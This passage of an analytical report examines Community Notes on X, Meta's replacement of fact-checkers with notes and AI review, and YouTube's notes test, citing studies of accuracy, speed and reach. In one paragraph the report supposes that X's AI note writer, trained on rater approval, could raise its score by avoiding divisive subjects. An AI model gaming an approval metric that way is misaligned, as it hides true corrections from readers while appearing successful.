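| Average over all raters | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Published? | Yes | No |

The averages are almost the same, but only Note A appeals to both groups. Note B would win a vote between the two because the larger group prefers it. The formula can predict −0.4 only because it has no lower limit. In practice, the smaller group would reject Note B, and 80% of all raters would still call it helpful.

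X has since added to these rules but kept the formula. A note now effectively needs ten ratings before X will publish it, up from five (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). X also holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) confirms that X still describes each person's viewpoint with a single number.

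One number may be too few to describe a rater's viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second number hardly improved the predictions, but their data came from a few thousand raters in the United States, and X now has contributors around the world. In a border dispute, left-wing and right-wing raters from one country may agree with each other against their neighbours. If the scale mainly separates left from right, the software could count national solidarity as agreement between opponents.

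### Whose ratings count

Contributors need a Rating Impact of at least 5 before they can write notes, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a review of research on the programme by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025). Rating Impact goes up when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it doesn't. X first applied the rule to newcomers, then extended it to everyone because it had greatly improved the average quality of notes, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

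The 2022 algorithm also filtered the raters. It scored all the notes provisionally, dropped raters whose ratings matched fewer than 66% of the resulting verdicts, and then scored the notes again. It also dropped note writers who had fewer than five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. The two filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

According to Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a rating generally counts towards a person's record only if it came before the note received its verdict, so raters can't build a good record by copying published verdicts. Later ratings still affect the note itself.

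Ratings earn credit only on notes that get a verdict, and most notes never get one. A rater who wants to start writing notes therefore has more reason to rate a note about an obvious scam than one about a disputed claim in a war. On a disputed note, a rater in the minority may also lose points for an honest rating. Alimohammadi and colleagues modelled this pressure to conform.

### Are published notes accurate and persuasive?

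Miller and colleagues report that Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the headline experiment, checked notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is impressive for volunteers, though they had a large medical literature to cite. This kind of audit also can't show how many accurate notes X never published or how many misleading posts nobody corrected.

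The volunteers who write notes rely partly on professional fact-checkers. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that one note in twenty explicitly refers to a fact-checking source, and that the share is higher on sensitive subjects. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers because notes seem to replace them, note writers will have fewer fact-checks to use.

Twitter tested whether notes change minds by showing survey respondents a potentially misleading tweet, with or without its note, and asking whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Twitter used that survey to pick its algorithm, so the result may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between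 Democrats and Republicans.

In the December survey, both Republicans and Democrats rated the notes the algorithm chose as more helpful than the alternatives, as its designers intended. The difference was about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

### What happens to a post after it gets a note

Twitter ran a randomised test during ordinary use of the site. Wojcik and colleagues report that people who saw notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet them. The company's records placed a few users in the wrong group, so the true effect was probably somewhat larger.

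Outside researchers can't randomly assign who sees a note, so they compare posts that have notes with similar posts that don't. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other posts that had spread similarly until the note appeared. Reposts fell by 46% after the note, according to Miller and colleagues' summary.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts on which volunteers had written notes. They matched posts with published notes to posts with unpublished ones, using features such as the topic and the author's follower count. They compared how reposting changed in each group from the hours before publication to the twelve hours after. Published notes reduced reposts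 by 62% on average.

Matching can't remove every difference between the posts. Raters may have failed to agree on a note because the post was less clearly false, and a clearly false post may lose its audience even without a note, as replies and news reports correct it. But reposting in the two groups followed parallel trends before the notes appeared, which makes a large bias less likely.

These estimates are compatible with Twitter's smaller one. Twitter's experiment measured how individual viewers reacted, while the outside studies counted all later reposts, and each prevented repost also reduces the number of people who see the post. If a note makes each viewer 30% less likely to repost, the first round of reposts after the note is 30% smaller than it would have been without the note, the second 51% smaller and the third 66% smaller. Chuai and colleagues similarly found that the reduction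 grew over time, from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. The effect was also larger for later posts, rising from about 25% in the programme's first two months to 70% near the end of the study.

In Chuai and colleagues' data, post authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a published note and 9.8% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion.

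Research that Mohammadi and colleagues review found 13% more anger and 16% more moral outrage in replies to posts after a note appeared, with stronger effects on political posts. Some of that anger may be at the post's author for misleading people, which would be a sign that the note had worked.

### Few notes, and most of them late

X published only 10.1% of the notes in Chuai and colleagues' data. The share has hardly changed, at 10.9% according to the Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Having several volunteers write about the same post doesn't help much. Another study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one published.

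When a note appeared, it came a median of 18 hours after the post. Within 6.25 hours, the average noted post had already received half of its reposts from the first 36 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that X eventually published appeared within those 6.25 hours.

Notes can work on individual posts while making little difference to the site as a whole. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after X expanded the programme. Likes and retweets fell in parallel for misleading and accurate posts, so the expansion had no statistically significant effect on engagement with misinformation in particular.

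Renault and colleagues (2024), another team in Mohammadi and colleagues' review, found that a note nearly halves a post's later reposts but typically arrives when the post has reached 80% of its audience. These figures allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. If reposts follow the same timing, a note prevents about 10% of a post's total reposts. If only 9% of the posts that volunteers try to correct get a note, and all the posts they try to correct are equally popular, the programme prevents about 1% of the reposts of all those posts. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in site-wide figures. If notes arrived when half of the reposts were still to come, each would prevent about 25% of the post's total instead of 10%.

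One study in the same review found that ordinary replies debunked 99.3% of misleading posts within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. But a reader has to open the replies and decide which to believe, whereas a note appears directly under the post.

In November 2025, X responded to complaints about slow notes by announcing a pilot of a new way to combine scores, according to a public comment published by Meta's Oversight Board (2025). The US think tank R Street found that in the following months, the median time from when a note was written to its verdict was about six hours. This figure isn't comparable with Chuai and colleagues' 18 hours, because it leaves out the time before anybody wrote the note.

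The delay is partly due to ratings being spread unevenly. R Street's totals work out at about 81 ratings for the average human-written note, eight times the effective minimum. Yet in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten, according to Miller and colleagues. Most volunteers rate notes on posts they come across, so notes on popular posts get many ratings while others get few. A language or subject with no volunteers gets no notes, as *Community Notes* points out, and the scoring rule can't correct for that.

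### True notes on divisive subjects

Critics argue that the rule fails where corrections matter most. On a divisive subject, one side may reject a note even if it is accurate, and the algorithm will then keep it hidden. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) conclude that the more polarising the content, the less likely an accurate note is to appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Simulations cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that a minority of biased raters can also suppress helpful notes.

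Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, foresaw this problem and wrote in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics. But they said it had so far produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. They had chosen to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones, which could damage the community and Twitter's reputation. A note that one side finds insulting is also unlikely to persuade that side, even if it is accurate.

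Renault and colleagues found in later work that, even with the agreement requirement, posts by Republicans were more likely than posts by Democrats to attract notes. If raters had rejected every correction of their own side, few notes on either party's posts would have been shown.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) gives some evidence that both a note's subject and how it is written affect whether X publishes it. X published 5.7% of human-written notes on politics and 7.1% on war and conflict, compared with 11.2% on celebrities and entertainment. But it published 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics, which suggests that the subject alone doesn't explain the low rate for human notes. Raters were also less likely to fault AI notes for bias or speculation, so many human notes may fail because of how they are written. The comparison isn't conclusive, because AI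 writers may pick political posts with clearer errors.

Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she reports that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a correction.

R Street classed 7,040 of roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes as short of ratings and the rest as blocked by the polarisation filter. By that count, the blocked notes would make up about half of everything the AI writers submitted. Some may have met real opposition. Others may only have lacked raters from the other side, and showing those to more varied raters could get them past the filter without weakening the rule.

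Neither side can say how many of the notes blocked by the filter were true. X's data are public, so independent fact-checkers could judge a random sample of them. X would have good reason to relax the rule if nearly all proved accurate, but keeping it might be justified if a third were false or misleading, even though some true notes would stay hidden.

### Software that writes the notes

By July 2025, the number of new notes had halved since January, according to PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose community notes*. X said this was partly because controversial topics such as the US election had passed. In July it invited developers to build AI note writers, and it admitted the first in September. People still rate all the notes.

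An AI writer must first submit 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Submitting guesses is a poor strategy because each unhelpful note cancels out a helpful one. Human writers have no such quota. Miller and colleagues found that on average 10.4% of their notes were rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which would be a hit rate of 1.4% by the same measure.

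R Street evaluated the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Share of verdicts that were "helpful" | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per published note | 304 | 908 |

Part of the gap arises because AI writers can submit notes only on posts they consider misleading, while 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading. Excluding those notes would raise the human rate to 10.8% at most. The 88.8% figure leaves out notes that the polarisation filter blocked and notes with too few ratings, so it does not mean that 88.8% of AI notes were good.

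The AI writers' main weakness is that they write notes on posts that don't need them. Raters said the post didn't need a note in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. R Street estimated that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes that they judged unnecessary.

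AI output has since grown quickly. In March 2026, AI accounts wrote 12.7% of new notes. Miller and colleagues report that by June, a single system called the Community Writer was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those published. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, so it produced nearly four times as many published notes per rating as all other writers combined. X's own Community Notes team built the system and runs it through the same interface that outside developers use.

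The Community Writer starts with posts where users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok then research the claim and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings. Since early 2026, X has been testing a feature that lets volunteers improve an AI draft through ratings and suggestions, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*.

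The Community Writer learns from raters' past approval, which is not quite the same as accuracy. A true but unwelcome correction counts as a failure in both the training data and the hit rate. An AI writer could therefore raise its score by avoiding divisive subjects, widening the gap that critics complain about. This hadn't obviously happened by March, since R Street found high AI publication rates on politics. Researchers should repeat the accuracy audit on AI notes, because the published comparisons rely on the same raters whose approval the Community Writer is trained on.

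So far, AI writers seem to have added more notes than they have displaced. Human volunteers wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month during R Street's study, with no clear decline. The number of notes X published each day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no notes proposed by humans, and 30% had none proposed by AI writers.

Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be so, but some of them would have written one if there had been no AI note. If the Community Writer's share of published notes was still 52% in September, all other writers combined were publishing about 11% fewer notes a day than the year before. Some of those notes came from other AI writers, so the decline in notes written by people would have been larger.

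A decline in human writing could eventually reduce the supply of raters too. Research cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found that first-time contributors were 5% more likely to stay if X published their note. If software covers the easy cases first, fewer newcomers will have a note published. Miller and colleagues hope that volunteers will find it satisfying to rate notes that go on to appear, and their system makes notes more likely to appear. X will need enough volunteers to keep rating, because AI-written notes can't appear without their ratings.

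## Meta's turn to user reports and Community Notes, and YouTube's notes test

On 7 January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in a post titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that users would replace professional fact-checkers in writing corrections in the United States. Kaplan also said that users would have to report lesser violations, because Meta's software would stop acting on these by itself.

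### The case against the software

Kaplan wrote that Meta had been using automated moderation to look for violations of every rule, and that this took down too much content that should have stayed up. In December 2024 the company removed millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted. He thought one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes, but he didn't explain how Meta had arrived at the estimate.

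Meta would now use the software mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would wait until a user reported the post. It would require a higher confidence score before the software removed anything, and in more cases several reviewers would have to agree. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, such a rule leads to fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations. Meta also dropped some of its restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, so some posts that had broken the rules no longer did.

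Kaplan complained that the fact-checkers, like everyone else, had biases that influenced what they chose to check. He wrote that their ratings had led to labels on legitimate political speech and reduced its reach.

Waiting for reports works better for some violations than others. The target of a bullying post often sees it and has a strong reason to report it. A post that insults a minority may circulate only among people who agree with it and won't report it. Somebody also has to see each lesser violation before Meta acts, which is the exposure that Sarah T. Roberts objected to.

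### Fewer mistakes, by Meta's count

Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes by the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%, measured weekly. In December, the company first published its precision, the share of removed items that had really broken the rules. It was more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, it was about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

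The precision figures suggest less progress than the 75% drop in mistakes does. Kaplan's estimate of one or two mistakes in ten already implied a precision of 80–90%, so Facebook's 91% could be a large improvement or hardly any. The number of mistakes can fall much faster than the share of removals that are wrong, because it also depends on how much Meta removes, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes only 375, 10% of them wrongly, its mistakes fall by 75%, to about 38. Most of that reduction comes from removing less. Meta's 75% covers the United States and its precision figures cover the whole world, so outsiders can't work out how much of the real reduction came from removing less.

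Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Almost all posts are never at risk of removal, so this ratio would be small under nearly any policy. Meta counted hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion would be 100 million mistakes.

An overall average can also hide poor performance on difficult rules. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam posts from Facebook each quarter, but fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 60% of ten million removals for violence and incitement were, overall precision would still be 91%. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, and the people who label the samples apply Meta's own rules.

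Precision does not count missed violations. Meta accounts for those by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. Prevalence changed most for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table lists the estimates with Meta's explanations for them, including those in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
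|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and Meta's effort to make fewer mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

On these figures, violent content's share of views tripled in 18 months, from six or seven views in 10,000 to 20 or 21. The January changes probably don't account for all of the increase, since retrained reviewers may find more violations in the same posts. Stricter labelling would also raise measured precision, because reviewers would agree with more of the removals. But Meta attributed part of the first increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes, which is an expected trade-off. Social Media Today objected that Meta was letting through harmful posts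 that its systems could have detected, and was presenting this as a success.

Both measures also depend on what the rules forbid. Posts that Meta decided to allow in January 2025 no longer count as violations, however many people see them. Meta could measure the effect of the change by having the same reviewers label one random sample of views under both the old rules and the new ones. It could also publish how many lesser violations users now report and how often those reports are correct, which it doesn't seem to have done.

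### AI reviews of user reports

Meta is meanwhile handing more of the review of these reports to AI, and said in December 2025 that large language models would let it handle reports with less human review over the next few years. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model takes over only after it has consistently done better than the existing system in every test. Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

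In early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says that AI reduced user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80%. This is useful evidence because the reports come from outside the company. People may also report less if they have given up on getting an answer, but that is unlikely to explain an 80% drop.

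Meta announced in March 2026 that it had also begun using AI to measure prevalence and that its next figures would reflect the change. Those figures showed nudity falling from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. Some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring. If the software that removes posts and the software that labels the samples miss the same violations, the statistics will omit them too. User reports could reveal these violations, but only if a person reads some of the reports.

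### From 900 notes to 50,000

Meta tested notes in March 2025 and launched them in April, using a scoring system built on X's published code. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old and a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Each note must link to a source, and a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

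The programme started slowly. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported in September 2025 that, according to Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, the company had published only 6% of the notes people had written. Influencer Marketing Hub's *Meta Expands Community Notes With User Alerts and Ratings* put the number written at 15,000, so about 900 had appeared in six months. A year later Meta gave much higher figures, which Mündges (2026) examines critically in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

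| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 70,000 | Over 1.4 million |
| Notes written | 15,000 | Not given |
| Notes published | About 900 | Over 50,000 |

The first 900 notes work out at about five a day. By October 2026 Meta was publishing about 240 a day.

Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, points out that 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors is only 0.036 notes each. That ratio is less worrying than it looks, because most contributors are needed as raters. On X, volunteers supplied 908 ratings for every human-written note that appeared. If Meta's system needs as many per note, 50,000 notes would take about 45 million ratings, or 32 from each contributor. The number of contributors still active would be more informative, but Meta hasn't given it.

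Meta also said that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Some may not have read the whole note, since part of the text may sit behind a "more" link and the sources take further clicks. The figure also leaves out people who saw the posts before the notes appeared. Meta notifies some people who commented on or reposted a post before it received a note, which should reach part of that earlier audience.

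### Notes and fact-check labels

Critics have compared the first 900 notes with the roughly 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the European Union over a similar period using fact-checkers' ratings. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that European fact-checkers called the gap evidence of a "systemic failure". But once fact-checkers had rated a claim, Meta's software found and labelled copies of it, so they did not examine all 35 million posts themselves. If each rating led to 1,000 labels, for example, 35 million labels would come from 35,000 ratings.

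The copies still matter to readers because a hoax often spreads through hundreds of pages that post the same thing. Under Meta's current rules, Meta may also ask people who rate a note whether it fits identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, and it adds the note to those posts if enough contributors agree. Mündges's statement that volunteers have to repeat the whole process for each duplicate is therefore no longer quite right. Asking contributors is slower than automatic matching, but it guards against putting a note on a post that quotes a hoax to mock it. Meta doesn't seem to have published how many copies carry notes.

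Meta's own comparison has the opposite problem. Meta says notes now label twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did in the United States. If each of its 240 daily notes appears on only one post, fact-checks labelled only 120 posts a day. In the European Union, Meta labelled 49.34 million items in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. The EU's larger market can't explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. Either Meta left out copies of fact-checked posts when it counted US fact-checks, or it now puts each note on a great many posts.

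### Two audits by Indicator

In its first audit of the programme, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for notes on Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that only 3.0% of them had a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts that AFP had checked. The posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about fraud in New York's mayoral election.

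The audit used posts that AFP had chosen to fact-check, which are not a random sample of false posts, and it did not cover Facebook or Threads. It also included posts from the months when Meta published about five notes a day, so posts from the summer of 2026 may have received notes more often. A Meta spokesperson replied that the programme was young and needed time. Still, AFP had already published the evidence a volunteer would need, so these posts should have been comparatively easy to correct.

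Mantzarlis concludes that, at the least, users are not adding context to the same claims that professionals check. Volunteers may instead have written notes on these posts that raters failed to agree on. More volunteers would help in the first case but might make little difference in the second. Outsiders can't tell which is more common because Meta doesn't release unpublished notes.

The second audit covered the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Meta's website links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, but Mantzarlis found that the page drew on a data feed that seemed to contain all the notes. He collected 6,519 notes between 4 October and 3 November and used Claude Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, to pick out those about US politics (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*). He checked 5% of the classifications himself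 and agreed with 90% of those.

The model classed 1,669 notes, about a quarter, as political. If it misclassified one note in ten and all the errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 36%. Either way, volunteers were not avoiding politics, a risk in a system that requires opponents to agree. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed fact-checkers to rate. But many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts.

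A note that raters find helpful may still correct nothing, so the figure of 50,000 notes overstates the number of corrections. The audit also couldn't show how many false political posts went without a note, because it started from the notes.

### The Oversight Board's conditions

Before expanding Community Notes beyond the United States, Meta asked its Oversight Board, an outside panel that it created and funds, which countries to leave out. The Board answered on 26 March 2026 in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It did not assess how well notes worked in the United States. Meta had given it only some general figures in confidence, so the Board relied mostly on research about X and acknowledged that Meta's platforms differ from X.

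It found that notes could help people express themselves and inform each other, but doubted that they could be Meta's main answer to harmful misinformation, partly because of delays. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain, five accounts that spread false information on X received more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they made at the height of the unrest got a note.

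The low number of published notes was another concern, and one feature of Meta's system may reduce it further. When users request a note on a post that software has flagged as possibly breaking the rules, Meta shows the post to fewer contributors until it has been reviewed. This protects contributors from unpleasant material, but it could keep notes off the posts that most need them.

Notes also depend on outside sources, including the professional fact-checkers whom Meta might stop paying. Losing the fact-checkers' work would affect volunteers most in countries with few independent newspapers.

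Meta shows a post to fewer people when a fact-checker rates it "false", but not when it gets a note. Critics see this as a weakness, but the Oversight Board considered it an appropriate way to protect free expression. Notes on X still reduced reposts, but demoting the false posts quickly would also have kept some people from seeing them before the notes appeared.

The Board then listed conditions under which Meta should withhold or delay notes.

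| Condition in the country | Main danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | The state identifies contributors and punishes them | Leave out until Meta proves that it can protect them |
| History of large disinformation networks | Organised accounts take over the ratings | Leave out at first |
| Crisis or long conflict | Manipulated, late or inflammatory notes | Do not introduce |
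| Major election where institutions are at risk | Misleading notes, or true ones that come too late | Do not launch before or during the vote if safeguards fall short |
| Languages Meta can't support | Some groups get few notes | Delay |
| Several overlapping social divisions | Majorities agree at a minority's expense | Extreme caution, after tests in more familiar settings |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Too few kinds of people take part | Leave out |

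Overlapping divisions are dangerous because a shared prejudice can look like agreement between opponents. Two large religious communities might normally rate notes differently but both dislike a third. If both rated a hostile note about the third community "helpful", the note would score well because it had support from both sides. The algorithm may also detect a division that has little to do with politics. An expert the Board consulted gave the example of contributors who split over a soccer star. Agreement between the star's fans and critics would be weak evidence that political opponents agree.

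Meta told the Oversight Board that it had found no organised manipulation so far. It admits contributors gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to sign up together, and it does not plan to let AI accounts submit notes as X does. The Board was still concerned about research on X suggesting that 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith could suppress a chosen note. On Meta's platforms, a published note can also disappear during its first two weeks if new ratings go against it, which gives an organised group time to vote it down.

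The Board advised Meta to give more weight to conditions in which notes could cause harm than to those in which they would fail to prevent it. For example, a leaked list of contributors could put people in prison, while a slow note leaves readers no worse off than before. The European fact-checkers' network said the Board had found notes inadequate as a standalone solution (EFCSN, 2026). The Board's wording is more conditional, and some of the network's members have a financial interest in Meta's fact-checking contracts.

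Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis told the Board that notes are unpaid "data labor" that benefits the platform. The objection is stronger for notes than for flags, because a note takes research and writing, and in the United States notes replace work that Meta used to pay for.

### Meta's answer and the test in Latin America

The Board asked Meta to submit, every six months during the initial expansion, its criteria for choosing countries and evidence of how it had applied them. In June 2026 Meta replied that it would implement this "in part". According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), the company intends to update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it considers, and to discuss the form of these reports later. It did not commit to the six-month schedule or say which countries it would leave out. It also had not published the detailed data on notes and ratings that it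 had told the Board it planned to release. In November it declined to tell Mantzarlis its plans.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the public won't see any notes during the test, and fact-checkers will keep working. Meta hopes that notes will eventually replace the fact-checkers. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* reported that the company gave no timeline and that Brazil was not included.

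Hiding the notes prevents several of the harms the Board described, since nobody outside the programme sees a hostile or manipulated note. It protects contributors less. The list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, both rated "not free" by Freedom House, whose rankings are among those the Board recommended. Once people there rate notes, Meta has a record of their opinions that the government might want. The Board wanted evidence from simulated attacks on the system before Meta launched notes in such countries, and Meta doesn't seem to have published any.

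LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 fact-checking and related organisations in 21 countries, had told the Board that it welcomed notes as a complement to other measures but did not think they were enough. Mündges adds that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers. For example, it has set no public target for how quickly notes should appear or what share of viral falsehoods they should cover.

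Meta could use the test to answer much of this, because both systems are running in the same countries at the same time. For every post that fact-checkers rate false, Meta could record whether a volunteer note would have appeared and how much later. It could also ask fact-checkers to judge a random sample of the notes that raters approved. Neither comparison was possible in the United States, where Meta ended fact-checking as it introduced notes.

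Even with a full launch and more volunteers, some readers would not see notes, because they appear only in countries where Meta has launched the programme. A false American post that carries a note in the United States appears without one in Germany. German fact-checkers could rate it, but according to Mündges, Meta discourages them from labelling posts by publishers abroad.

### YouTube's notes

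YouTube began testing notes in June 2024, half a year before Meta's announcement. It invited a small number of people to write notes on videos, for example to explain that a song was a parody or that old footage did not show a current event. According to Neowin, participants needed a channel more than six months old with no strikes in the previous year. The test ran on mobile in the United States, in English.

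Unlike X and Meta, YouTube has outside evaluators rate the notes, according to its post *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*. These evaluators also assess YouTube's search results and recommendations. They mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful and give a reason. As on X, a bridging algorithm then determines which notes appear.

This arrangement avoids several problems that X has had. YouTube can assign evaluators to any note, so a note on an obscure video doesn't have to wait for volunteers to come across it, and a political group can't flood the ratings by signing up its supporters. But each note takes up evaluators' time, which makes the system harder to expand. The algorithm may also have fewer real disagreements to bridge, because if YouTube's evaluators set aside their own politics, as Google tells its search raters to do, their ratings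 will reveal little about their viewpoints.

YouTube listed the feature among its updates in November 2024 as open to eligible viewers, and it has invited more writers since the test began. It had also said that it aimed to have contributors rate notes as the test went on. But in March 2026, YouTube's *Write notes on videos* page still described a waitlist, writing limited to English-language accounts in the United States, and rating by the outside evaluators. The page's two sample notes explain how to tell a seal from a sea lion and that cassowaries can't fly.

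YouTube doesn't seem to have published how many notes people have written, how many appeared or whether they were accurate. Meta's critics can use a 6% publication rate and a public feed. An outsider studying YouTube could start, as Indicator did, with a list of videos that fact-checkers have found false, and count how many carry a note.
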